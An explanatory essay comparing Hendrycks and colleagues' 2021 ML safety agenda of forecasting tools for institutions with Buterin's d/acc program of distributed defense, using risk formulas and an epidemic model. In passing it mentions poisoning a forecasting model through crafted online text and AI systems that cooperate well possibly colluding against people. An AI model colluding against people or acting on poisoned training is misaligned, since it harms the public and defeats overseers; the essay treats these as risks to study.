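# Stronger Institutions or Distributed Defense: Two Models of Resilience to AI

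## What resilience means and who could provide it

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand, limit and recover from harm, as distinct from preventing the harm at its source. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it means the ability to cope when prevention fails, for example after someone has used an AI model to break into a hospital's computers or to help design a pathogen. Who should provide that ability is an open question.

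*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a machine learning (ML) research agenda that included forecasting and advisory tools for political leaders and command centers. This agenda would strengthen central institutions, meaning bodies that decide or act for many others, such as a government, a regulator or a military command. The other model comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for speeding up technology that favors defense and does not rely on large central actors. He named the program d/acc, for defensive accelerationism, and restated it in *d/acc* (2025), where the "d" also stands for decentralized, democratic and differential. Buterin's program is a form of distributed defense, meaning protection that many separate people and organizations can run themselves without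 permission from a central institution. The two models differ in emphasis. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted ML tools that patch insecure code, which anybody could run, and Buterin accepts some government intervention where cultural pressure fails.

Suppose a new airborne virus starts to spread in a large city. In one scenario, the health ministry has good forecasting software that gives officials a reasonable estimate, within days, of the chance that the outbreak will fill the hospitals. They open extra wards and ask people to stay home earlier than they otherwise would have. In another, the ministry notices nothing unusual, but schools, offices and flats already filter their air and most households keep cheap tests, so people who carry the virus find out sooner and infect fewer others. Neither approach stops the virus from arising, and both are still proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues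 mention epidemics among the events that an ML forecaster might predict, but they did not test such a tool in a ministry. Buterin expects cleaner air to slow the spread of disease drastically but does not measure how much.

### Prevention and resilience

The distinction between preventing a danger and coping with it is older than the AI debate. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky (1988) contrasted two strategies for handling the risks of modern technology. Anticipation means predicting a danger and preventing it before it does damage. Resilience means coping with an unpredicted danger after it appears and learning from the experience. In one of his examples, a ban on the sale of certain drugs is anticipation, while an industry able to invent new drugs for new diseases is resilience.

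Wildavsky, a political scientist, accepted that a society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he held that resilience is usually the better strategy. Prevention requires a correct guess about which danger is coming, and money and effort spent preventing the wrong one are wasted. A general capacity to respond helps with whatever danger arises, and each error leaves people better prepared for the next. But a society learns only from errors it survives, and the AI debate is partly about errors it might not survive.

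He also tied anticipation to control from a single center, but it is worth separating when a protection is put in place from who is in charge of it. The ministry's forecast is anticipation by a central body, yet the officials use it to reduce the harm from an outbreak already under way. The air filters went in years earlier, and nobody had to guess which virus they would be needed for.

Later writers have drawn the boundary in different places. Lodge (2009), who applied Wildavsky's pair to natural disasters, classed building defenses as anticipation and dealing with the aftermath as resilience. The International Risk Governance Council's resource guide (IRGC 2018) assigned preparing a system for threats of a known kind and intensity to ordinary risk assessment, and reserved "resilience" mainly for recovery and adaptation afterwards. Under either definition, a flood wall is not resilience.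 Under the broader definition, prevention acts on the source of a harm and resilience acts on everything downstream of it, so a flood wall counts as resilience because it does nothing to the rain. The broader definition better suits a comparison of protective technologies, since most of what Buterin wants to build resembles the flood wall.

### What each response changes

A formula from general risk analysis helps to show where a given protection does its work. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, write it, in its extended form, as

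Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

A hazard is a source of danger, and in the formula the word covers how severe and how widespread the danger is. Exposure is how much people, property or systems come into contact with it. Vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage from that contact. The ability to cope includes recovering from an accident. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of a chemical plant, whose owners can use less dangerous chemicals (hazard), build far from where people live (exposure) or hand out protective clothing (vulnerability).

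The formula is notional. The "×" indicates only that the terms interact, so the formula isn't meant for calculating a numerical result. It does show that a severe hazard harms no one if no one is exposed to it. The formula describes the risk from one particular hazard and doesn't include how likely that hazard is. To get an overall figure, an analyst weights the risk from each hazard by that hazard's probability and adds up the results.

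In the case of the virus, filters reduce exposure, and so do tests if people who test positive stay home. A vaccine reduces vulnerability, and spare hospital beds raise the ability to cope. These terms also affect one another in an epidemic. Each infection that a filter prevents leaves less virus in circulation, so lower exposure this week makes the hazard less widespread next week.

The ministry's forecast changes the terms only through what officials do in response, but they can change every term at once by tracing and isolating the first cases, advising people to keep apart, sending vaccine to the elderly and opening wards. Hendrycks and Mazeika claim the same breadth for systemic safety, the part of the 2021 agenda that uses machine learning to reduce dangers in the setting where AI is used. They say it can lower hazard, exposure and vulnerability. That breadth is the best argument for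 better-informed institutions, but their response depends on a chain of people believing the forecast and acting on it in time. A filter affects fewer terms, but it works even when officials aren't paying attention.

The denominator of the formula, the ability to cope, matters for AI in particular. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that if people lost control of a very capable AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the risk in the formula would then have no upper limit. They treat existential risks, which would permanently curtail humanity's potential, the same way, because recovery is impossible by definition and a society therefore cannot tolerate even one. Wildavsky's preference for learning from error does not work for such risks. Resilience can still help, but only by reducing the terms in the numerator, by keeping a bad event from reaching everyone or from doing its full damage.

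### Offense, defense and the order of inventions

Whether people can protect themselves also depends on what protection costs them. The offense-defense balance is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of protecting against the attack. Buterin defines an attack very broadly, as doing something against a person's interests that the person feels a need to react to. He calls technologies that make attacks easier offense-favoring and those that make them harder defense-favoring. Hendrycks and colleagues reason about the same balance in computer security. They write that security work aims to raise the attacker's costs, and they worried that ML could give attackers more options that take almost no effort. They advised concentrating on techniques that are clearly defensive, and the two models agree on this point.

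If technology sets the balance, the order in which inventions arrive matters. This is the reasoning behind differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of the dangerous ones they guard against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, goes through the original passage line by line. Bostrom argued that with many independent powers and limited surveillance, nobody can reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Because people can still influence the speed and order of development, Bostrom concluded that they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce hazards.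 Nielsen thinks this is too dismissive of bans, noting that he benefits from the locks on his house even though they would not stop a determined burglar.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators, with low-emission energy as the precedent. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, they sort technologies into four kinds:

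- Risk-increasing technologies cause harm, whether gradually or through the potential for a catastrophe. Cheap DNA synthesis is a plausible case, since it could let someone order the parts of a pathogen by mail.
- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as when a synthesis company's machines refuse to make dangerous sequences.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and reduce the risk from it. Air filters and vaccines belong here.
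- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk, such as a laboratory method that needs no live virus.

The DNA and virus examples illustrate how the scheme fits the earlier distinction between prevention and resilience. Safety and substitute technologies act on the source of harm, so they belong to prevention. Defensive technologies are the ones that contribute to resilience, and d/acc puts them first. Buterin describes d/acc to effective altruists as a rebranding of differential technology development with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

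The scheme is demanding because somebody must be able to foresee what a technology will do and change how soon it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible, and they present the approach as one lens among several, not a substitute for broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the idea but keeps the same requirement. The intended actors are governments that fund research and regulate technology, along with philanthropic funders and companies. So the idea d/acc descends from already relies on a fair amount of anticipation, some of it by central institutions.

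Foresight is hard partly because it can be unclear whether a technology is defensive. Nielsen recalls that many analysts objected to the American plan of the 1980s for a shield against long-range missiles, because a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, meanwhile, is a means of mass destruction whose purpose is to deter. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side. Nielsen still counts vaccines as protective on balance, and finds many present-day cases, such as fire-resistant building materials, reasonably clear. He is doubtful about long-run bets on new technologies, and that doubt seems justified. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) adds that the order in which technologies arrive can be enough to change the answer, since an effective missile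 shield that exists before many countries have missiles makes for a different world from one that arrives afterwards.

### Three meanings of "decentralized"

In the same essay, Nielsen treats safety as something a society can produce too little of. Some of it lies outside the dangerous technology, spread through institutions and surroundings, and the market will not supply all of it. That raises the question of who will supply the rest. Calling the supply "decentralized" is ambiguous because the word combines three questions: who builds a protection, who operates it from day to day, and who decides when and against whom it is used. The answers can differ for a single protection, as a few cases show.

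| Protection | Who builds it | Who operates it | Who decides on its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak forecasts for a health ministry | A research group or contractor | Ministry staff | Ministers and officials |
| Air filter bought for a home | Competing manufacturers | The household | The household |
| Air filters under a building code | Competing manufacturers | Building owners | The government that writes the code |
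| Government-funded vaccine with an open recipe | The state pays, local laboratories make it | Clinics, or recipients themselves | A regulator, then each recipient, unless the state makes it compulsory |
| Scam blocking in a crypto wallet | One company | Software on each user's device | The company that keeps the list |

The two rows on air filters describe the same machines and differ only in who decides whether to install them. A person who objects to central power would probably object to a building code that requires the filters, but not to the filters themselves.

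The vaccine is a mixed case. Buterin hopes for open-source vaccines that laboratories around the world could make and people could give themselves as a nose spray, all within a month of an outbreak. If a government paid for the research, funding would be central and production local, but neither would determine who may or must take the vaccine. The government would give up much of its control over supply by publishing the recipe, but if it kept the recipe secret, it could still choose who goes without, which is how Nielsen's vaccine becomes a weapon.

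Conversely, a private defense can look distributed but be centrally controlled. MetaMask, a widely used cryptocurrency wallet, automatically blocks its users from visiting sites in its database of known scams. No state is involved, and the software runs on millions of devices, but one company decides what counts as a scam. Buterin praises this protection and would like something like it built into every wallet, or even every browser. He concedes that it has to draw on the judgment of a large and sophisticated group of people, because scams are harder to define than break-ins. Elsewhere in the essay he warns against central choke points whose operators impose their own definitions of who is good and bad, and a blocklist built into every browser could become one.

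Email has already become partly centralized in this way. Its protocols still let anyone run a mail server, but the need to block spam has favored a handful of very large providers, and Buterin observes that hosting one's own mail or starting a new service has become very hard. This happened without any government order, because large providers were better at protecting people from spam. Those providers now decide which messages reach most of the world's users.

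## The 2021 agenda of better tools for institutions

Spam filtering gave a few companies a power that nobody had planned to give them. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues worried instead that people who already hold power would use it badly. Three of the four research areas in their agenda concern the AI model itself: helping it withstand attacks and unusual conditions (robustness), detecting when something is wrong with it (monitoring), and giving it goals that match what people value (alignment). The fourth concerns the setting in which people use the model. They argue that an insecure or turbulent setting makes a model more likely to fail or be misdirected. Even a well-behaved model can do great damage if criminals take over its server, or if the government that controls it misreads a rival's intentions.

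In September 2021 they called this fourth area external safety. They put the part about institutions under the heading "informed decision making" and described it as a speculative approach. In June 2022 they renamed the area systemic safety and the part about institutions "improved epistemics and decision making". The proposed tools stayed the same, so mostly the framing changed, but the newer words fit the subject better. "External" puts the danger outside the model, while "systemic" covers the model together with its operators, their managers and the institutions around them. Epistemics, meaning how well a person, an institution or a public forms accurate beliefs, is also broader than being informed, since a cabinet can have every relevant report and still reason badly about them.

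### Forecasts and advice for people in charge

Hendrycks and colleagues intended these tools for political leaders and the command and control centers that direct military forces. Both already relied on human forecasts for many decisions, and by 2021 some forecasts had begun to draw on machine learning.

A forecaster in this sense assigns probabilities to events that could happen within the next few months or years, such as an invasion or an epidemic. Others score the forecasts for correctness and calibration. Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose ten out of 100 border disputes turn into wars. A forecaster who says "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding where to send mediators. It would be far more useful, and just as well calibrated, to say "50%" for twenty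 of the disputes, including all ten that end in war, and "0%" for the rest.

Forecasting requires people to combine information from many scattered sources, which they find hard. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that an ML system could take in more information, work faster, consider several perspectives and stay nonpartisan. They suggested testing such a system on pivotal historical events, giving it only data from before each event, so that researchers could get results at once instead of waiting years to check its forecasts.

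This test is harder to run than it sounds. If the training data includes any text written after the event, the model may be recalling the outcome instead of predicting it. A test of only pivotal events would also favor a model that always predicts trouble, so it needs plenty of crises that came to nothing. In an Effective Altruism Forum post that covers many of the same research areas, Hendrycks and a co-author say that a benchmark would also have to span decades of history to measure how well a model predicts rare, extreme events, and that building one would take substantial engineering work.

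The agenda's other tool is an advisory system that suggests which questions to ask. Such a system might turn up a risk that nobody has thought of, whereas a forecast can refine the estimate of a risk that somebody has already defined. If a defense minister wants to know whether a neighbor's military exercise is cover for an invasion, a forecasting tool might put the chance at 15%. An advisory system could add the base rate (how often exercises of that size have led to invasions) and describe the most similar cases. It might also name a third country whose reaction the minister's staff had overlooked. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that such systems would eventually propose options too and point out the trade-offs between them, so that the minister sees more choices than mobilizing the army or doing nothing.

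### The argument as a chain of premises

Hendrycks and colleagues do not set out their reasoning in numbered steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Institutions will direct the most powerful AI systems.
2. The gravest errors of institutions come from misperception during crises.
3. Machine learning can correct misperception.
4. Leaders will use the resulting tools well.
5. Rash decisions and unintended escalation will therefore become rarer.

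Their opening claim is that institutions "may" direct the most powerful future systems, and the "may" is reasonable. Hendrycks and Mazeika report an argument that the rising cost of computing power and data could leave fewer and fewer people in control of the most powerful AI. If that happens, those people's judgment will matter a great deal. But Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn that someone could steal a powerful AI system, unlike earlier weapons, just by copying and pasting it. A malicious person with a copy would not need an institution to use it.

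The proposed tools would also go to different people from those who might steer AI. Elsewhere in the 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues expect that companies may set the goals of powerful ML systems, and note that companies do not solely pursue the public interest. Yet they propose forecasts for political leaders and military commanders. Even with excellent forecasts, a president has little influence over a model that a private company trains and runs, unless the law provides some.

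The main evidence for the claim about misperception is the Cold War. Nuclear weapons worked as designed, but misunderstanding and political turbulence brought the world close to catastrophe several times. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that a reliable technology can still be unsafe in the wrong circumstances, and they expected crises to become similarly risky as militaries turn ML into weapons. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. They write that leaders make egregious errors when they have little foresight, passions are inflamed, and time is so short that a decision may rest on gut reaction.

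This history is good evidence that misperception between nuclear powers is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that misperception explains most of the gravest errors, because some of the worst institutional behavior comes from people who understand the situation. Both papers mention Volkswagen, which designed cars to get around emissions monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention companies that told customers cigarettes were healthy and companies that cut corners on safety. A better forecast would not have changed what Volkswagen's engineers did, since they already knew what the cars emitted and needed a reason to behave differently.

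### Can a model correct what leaders believe?

In their forum post, Hendrycks and his co-author judged forecasting for leaders to be fairly far beyond the models of the time. They based their case for the agenda on what ML could become. Evidence on how well it forecasts now, and on whether leaders listen, came later. Some difficulties, however, do not depend on how good the model is.

The events leaders most need to foresee are rare, so even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that one tense week in a hundred ends in an attack, and that a warning system catches 90% of the attacks but raises a false alarm in 10% of the other weeks. Over 1,000 tense weeks, it would give nine correct warnings and 99 false ones, so only about one warning in twelve would be right. The warning is still worth having, because it raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1% to about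 8%. But a leader who takes it to mean that an attack is coming and mobilizes could provoke a war that neither side wanted. The tool therefore has to report the 8% probability, and the leader has to base decisions on it.

Rivals could also tamper with the tool. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that an attacker can post a few carefully crafted sentences or images online to plant hidden flaws in a future model trained on them. A forecasting system that learns from news, social media and other public text would be an obvious target. A state planning a surprise would have good reason to make the other side's forecasts reassuring. The agenda's work on institutions therefore depends on its work on robustness and monitoring, and Hendrycks and colleagues do treat the four areas as interdependent layers of protection.

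Taleb, a writer on risk whose book *Antifragile* is among the criticisms Hendrycks cites, goes further and argues that relying on forecasts gives people a false sense of security and leaves them more exposed to rare, extreme events. The objection has some force against a government that replaces its spare hospital beds with a forecast of how many it will need, but less against one that uses the forecast to decide when to open beds it already has. Forecasts are a poor substitute for the capacity to respond, but the 2021 agenda did not propose them as a substitute.

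### Will leaders use the tools well?

Hendrycks and colleagues warned against over-reliance, writing that even an accurate forecasting tool needs caution and must present its results in a way that does not encourage its operators to take more risks. Road safety raises the same worry, since a driver with better brakes may drive faster. A general who trusts a system to warn of escalation in time might move troops closer to a border than he would without it.

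Hendrycks and Mazeika supply a stricter test. Their checklist for researchers to examine whether their work lowers the risk of catastrophe includes the question of whether an approach depends strongly on human reliability. They base this on a rule they call Gilb's law: "Any system which depends on human reliability is unreliable." A tool that advises leaders does badly on this test because it can work only through a person, but removing the person would be worse. In the same paper, they count discussions among military leaders about giving AI decisive control over nuclear silos as a cause for concern, and warn that an accident in an automated retaliation system could set off a major war.

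Practice with these tools before a crisis would help. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that the decisions people make in a crisis depend on the ideas and methods already available, so researchers should develop safety methods beforehand. The same reasoning applies to the officials who use the tools. Officials who have compared a tool's forecasts with real outcomes through several quiet years have some basis for deciding whether to trust it in an emergency, which they would lack if they first saw it during a missile alert.

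All this assumes that the leader wants to avoid harm. Better judgment would also help an aggressive leader, for example through an accurate forecast that an attack would succeed. Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that better tools would help leaders handle the power of future technology more prudently, but they also say that states and political parties use technology to spread their own narratives and could use AI to tailor disinformation to each person. Some of the institutions that receive better tools could therefore also be making it harder for everyone else to judge what is true.

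### When the problem is incentives

Even if the tools work and leaders use them carefully, escalation becomes rarer only if the leaders' reasons for escalating were mistaken. Competition can push people toward danger even when they see it clearly. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that the nation with the most intelligent AI could have a strategic advantage, which makes it hard for any nation to refrain from building more powerful AI weapons. Two governments with perfect forecasts of each other's programs might both keep building. Inside companies, pressure to compete and be productive can lead teams to cut corners and ignore troubling signs. Rules can counter this, but Hendrycks and Mazeika note that rules often address failures after they have happened.

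Information can affect incentives, though. Hendrycks and his co-author point out that some developers might release a system hastily because they believe their competitors are further along than they really are. Better information reduces the pressure to race only to the extent that developers overestimate their rivals' progress. If a company thinks a rival will launch in two months but the rival is actually a year away, a good forecast removes the reason to skip ten months of testing. If the rival really will launch in two months, a good forecast confirms the pressure to hurry.

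The argument is most convincing for a short crisis between opponents who both want to avoid war and don't know that about each other. In such a crisis, misperception is most of the problem, and a small correction could save a great many lives. The argument is much less convincing for years of competition over AI itself, in which each side understands the other's position and dislikes it. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly warn in their checklist that a safety method that greatly reduces capability or costs a developer a lot of money may not be viable unless firm regulations require it. A forecast might persuade a regulator that the rule is necessary, but someone still has to write it and enforce it against companies that would rather not comply.

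### From leaders' beliefs to cooperation

Hendrycks and Mazeika widened the case for better judgment in 2022. They treat "leadership epistemics" as one of many background factors that make accidents more or less likely, alongside an organization's attitude to safety, its safety team's resources and the competitive pressure it faces. The term covers the awareness and prudence of leaders and the collective intelligence of an organization, so it applies to an AI company or a regulator as much as to a head of state. They add that epistemic tools could protect leaders from highly persuasive AI and point out inconsistencies in their thinking.

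They also made cooperation a full part of systemic safety, where the 2021 agenda had mentioned it only as a possible addition. They gave each part one to three points for importance (how much risk the work would remove if it went well), neglectedness (how little attention it gets), and tractability (how much progress more resources would bring). They call the ratings rough estimates.

| Part of systemic safety | What researchers would build | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
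|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberdefense | Detectors for intruders and malicious programs | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Epistemics | Forecasts and advice for political leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperation | AI systems that cooperate well with people and with each other | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Work on cooperation is the part of the program that comes closest to addressing incentives, which can lead even informed leaders to escalate. It aims to help people and AI systems escape situations such as arms races, in which each party responds sensibly to the others but everyone ends up worse off. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it their highest rating for importance and their lowest for tractability. The forum post also objects that this work could backfire, since AI systems that are good at cooperating might also be good at colluding against people.

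The epistemic tools received only a middling rating for importance because, as Hendrycks and his co-author explain, better epistemics could help with developing and deploying AI but would not by itself solve any fundamental problem in AI safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the area tentative because research on forecasting might also make AI models more capable in general, including at dangerous tasks. The forum post lists a related objection, that prediction is the essence of intelligence. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought the work would do less for safety if researchers could not improve forecasting without also improving general capabilities, and the forum post says that such work should then be discouraged. These are modest claims for a proposal to improve the judgment of people who command armies, and criticizing the agenda as a faith in wise rulers would misrepresent it.

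### Better judgment without more power

The 2021 agenda included tools for individuals as well as institutions, so it does not fit the description of a centralizing alternative to d/acc. Cyberdefense, including the code-patching tools that anybody could run, took up half of the original fourth area. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted ML systems that detect intruders and predict the next phase of a cyberattack. They wanted researchers to judge the warnings by how early and accurate they are and how well they explain the threat. Their possible additions included auditing tools to help regulators oversee the ML industry.

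They concentrated on technical research because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers, but they wrote that policy and governance work would be integral to using ML safely and acknowledged the limits of technical solutions to social problems. They wanted to help institutions make better use of their existing powers, and nowhere proposed new powers for governments, wider surveillance or the transfer of decisions from citizens to officials.

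By 2022 the analysis explicitly included the danger of concentrated power. Hendrycks and Mazeika list value lock-in as a hazard, in which technology perpetuates the values of a particular powerful group. They describe a regime that uses AI for pervasive surveillance and oppressive censorship. Its subjects may be unable to overcome it, especially if they have come to depend on it. The people who build such systems may have reasons to strengthen their own position even when they know that they are doing harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend separation of duties as a principle of safe design, so that no single agent can control or misuse a system alone. In the forum post, Hendrycks and his co-author similarly argue that if several AI agents share power, one failure is less likely to bring down everything at once.

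The post also mentions tracking and regulating the flow of the specialized chips that AI requires, so that no single AI system becomes more powerful than all the others combined. This would use central control to keep power decentralized, so it is hard to assign to either model.

The agenda lacks an account of who gets the tools. A government with excellent forecasts has an advantage over anyone without them, even if it gains no new legal powers. It could use them to send food before a famine, or to arrest a protest's organizers the night before. Hendrycks and Mazeika's remedies for value lock-in are mostly research projects, such as models that take several moral views into account and AI systems that help groups escape bad arrangements. None of these would determine whether an opposition party, a newspaper or a neighboring country can see the same forecasts as the government.

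## Defensive accelerationism and protection without a trusted center

Buterin planned for the possibility that the wrong people, or the wrong AI systems, end up with the best tools. He published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called for faster technological progress in a widely read manifesto. At the time, people who feared AI were arguing with "effective accelerationists" (e/acc), who wanted to speed up technology in general. Buterin shared much of the accelerationists' enthusiasm, but he thought that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone would not lead to the right direction. He also saw too many plans to save the world that would give a small group extreme and opaque power and hope they used it well.

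Both sides liked the essay. When Buterin discussed it with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours in 2024, the interviewer thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account warning that AI could kill everyone had shared with approval.

### Four premises

The argument, which Buterin developed further in *d/acc* in January 2025, rests on roughly four premises:

1. Some technologies make attack easier and others make defense easier.
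2. Free and democratic government survives more easily where defense is easy.
3. Protection should not depend on good people, or good AIs, being in charge.
4. Deliberate effort can steer technology toward defense.

He concludes that people should speed up technologies that make defense easier and that spread power instead of concentrating it.

Buterin's evidence for the second premise is mostly geographical. Switzerland leaves large powers to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and many Swiss don't know who their president is. He credits the country's survival partly to clever politics and partly to mountains that make it hard to invade. He makes a similar point about Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose peoples stayed outside the control of the surrounding states. He contrasts these places with the Eurasian steppe, where communities have few natural barriers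 against armies. Where defense is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

Buterin has another reason for linking defense to freedom, which comes from a funding experiment. Gitcoin Grants, a program for Ethereum-related projects, used a formula that favors projects with many small donors. In one round, some of the biggest winners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community considered harmful. Buterin proposed letting people also pay a dollar in the next round to take money away from a project, and lots of people hated it. He concluded that groups find it much harder to agree on punishments than on rewards, and that this is why even very democratic organizations often leave punishment to a central board.

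Defensive technology reduces how often anyone has to make such decisions. If computers are hard to break into, police have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. This is arguably the better of the two arguments, because it explains how protection could reduce the demand for central power and doesn't depend on a few favorable examples from geography.

The third premise can hold even if leaders are good. A lock on a door works under both honest and corrupt governments, so its owner doesn't need to predict which they will have. But this kind of protection may be weaker than what a competent and honest center could provide.

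For the fourth premise, Buterin points to environmental problems that people solved on purpose. The ozone layer is recovering because of international agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels improved because concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and led governments and companies to pay for research. These are good examples of steering, but governments did much of the steering.

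Buterin also gives a smaller example that involves no government. The computers that run Ethereum can use several different programs, and a bug in one program does less damage if no single program dominates. Social pressure helped reduce the share of Prysm, the leading program, from above 70% to below 45%. Buterin stresses that this drop took coordinated effort and did not happen through the market alone.

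### The four fields

Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. The world of atoms includes physical defense, for large things, and biological defense, for small ones. He divides the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyberdefense covers cases where agreement is easy, such as a hacker emptying someone's wallet, and information defense covers cases where it is hard, such as misinformation.

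In physical defense, he thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated than missile shields, because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than the initial blast and radiation. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the war. Users need a dish and electricity, but not an intact cable to the nearest city. Starlink is more robust than a cable network, but it is not decentralized, because one company, SpaceX, runs the satellites and can decide where the service works.

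EPIWATCH, an example from biological defense, searches openly available data for early signs of an epidemic. This is close to the forecasting that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted for political leaders, but because the data is public, a university or a charity can run such a system as well as a ministry can.

A zero-knowledge proof, the cyber example, is a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. Someone could use the digital signature in their passport to prove to a website that they are a citizen of a certain country and have not already registered, without revealing who they are. The website can keep out thousands of fake accounts without collecting its users' names. The method still depends on a trusted issuer, in this case the government that issues the passport.

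Information defense includes prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as estimates of probability. Buterin finds them helpful for judging which news matters as events unfold, such as when OpenAI briefly dismissed its chief executive in 2023. Their main practical flaw is that few people trade on any but the most prominent questions, and he suggests AI traders could trade on the others. He also praises Community Notes, a system for adding context to social media posts.

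He admits that "defense" is a strained word for some of these technologies, such as a tool that helps a community find points of agreement, which has no attacker to stop. In 2025 he added what he called a third dimension to the scheme, running from technologies that help people survive to those that help them thrive. Solar panels with batteries do both, because they provide cheap energy in normal times and keep a house running when the grid fails.

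### Dropping one element at a time

To show why he wants defense, decentralization and acceleration together, Buterin considers in *d/acc* what happens without each of them.

Without defense, the program becomes a decentralized version of e/acc, in which many people build powerful technology of every kind. This may avoid a dictatorship by one group. But if attacking stays easier than defending, either a catastrophe happens or somebody offers to protect everyone and then never gives up that role. This approach also leaves people with no way to respond if AI systems as a whole become more powerful than humans.

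Without decentralization, a central authority builds and controls the defenses. Buterin objects that this authority is often itself the source of the danger.

Without acceleration, society tries to be safe by slowing down. Buterin thinks this gives up too many of the benefits of technology and is unstable, because whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing gets ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in some cases, notably against the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't expect it to work forever.

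The test gives a reason for wanting each element, but it doesn't show that the three are achievable together. The objection to slowing down also applies to d/acc. If rivals will cheat on an agreement to advance slowly, some will also ignore a norm against building offensive technology. Buterin's program can survive some cheating if its defenses are good enough, because they remain useful when others cheat.

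### The imagined pandemic of 2042

*d/acc* contains a short story about how this might work in 2042. Early detection has already stopped two potential pandemics. Now there is a third, and prediction markets give a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. A day after the virus's genetic sequence becomes known, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it from a single breath. Open-source instructions for a vaccine should follow within weeks. Most people take no action and rely on the filters and ventilation around them.

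Two months later, the pandemic has disappeared. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeped and stayed home when they tested positive. Together with the filters, this pushed the transmission rate below 1. Simulations show the disease might otherwise have been five times worse than Covid.

Buterin gives no calculation, but a simple one shows how much the happy ending depends on the virus:

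R = R0 × (1 − f) × (1 − c × e)

R0 is the average number of people one infected person would infect if nobody had immunity or protection. Air filtering cuts transmission by f. A share c of people follow the advice, and following it reduces transmission by e. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose R0 is 3, filters cut transmission by 40%, 60% of people comply, and compliance is 80% effective. Then R = 3 × 0.6 × 0.52, or about 0.94. The table varies these illustrative numbers, except for the effectiveness of compliance, e, which stays at 0.8.

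| R0 | Cut from filters (f) | Share who comply (c) | R | Outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 60% | 1.56 | Grows |
| 3 | 40% | none | 1.80 | Grows |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 0.94 | Shrinks slowly |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 0.47 | Shrinks fast |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 1.87 | Grows |
| 6 | 70% | 60% | 0.94 | Shrinks slowly |

If R0 is 3, neither the filters alone nor the masks and tests alone would stop the virus, but together they bring R just below 1. R would rise above 1 if compliance fell below about 56%. If R0 is 6, the same protections leave R at about 1.9 and the outbreak keeps growing.

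An R just below 1 also doesn't end a pandemic in two months. If each round of infection takes five days, two months is 12 rounds, and at an R of 0.94, 10,000 infections would fall only to about 4,500. R would have to be about 0.46 to bring 10,000 infections down to one in that time. So Buterin's story requires much better filters than those in the first example, unless the vaccine arrives in time to help reduce infections.

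The defense slows the outbreak even though it fails to stop it. With an R0 of 6 and no protection, one infection leads to about 47,000 new infections in the sixth round, a month later. With protection that lowers R to 1.87, it leads to about 43. The slower spread could leave enough time to make and distribute a vaccine.

The formula is a simplification. Filters help less between people who share a bed than between strangers in a large office, and people who ignore the advice may live near each other, so the virus could keep spreading among them even if the average R looks safe. But the formula does help show whether the response in the story can stay voluntary. With R0 at 6 and the weaker filters, about 90% of people would have to comply to stop the growth, and a government that cannot persuade that many will be tempted to use compulsion, which Buterin wants to avoid. If filters cut transmission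 by 68% instead of 40%, 60% compliance would be enough. Improving f is therefore the best way for d/acc to avoid compulsion.

### Mountains and castles

It is less certain that easy defense makes people free than the Swiss example suggests. Buterin offers a handful of cases rather than a comparison across many countries, and there are counterexamples. Afghanistan is mountainous but has little history of liberal government, while Mongolia has been a democracy since the early 1990s despite being on the steppe. Even in mountainous Switzerland, women could not vote in federal elections until 1971.

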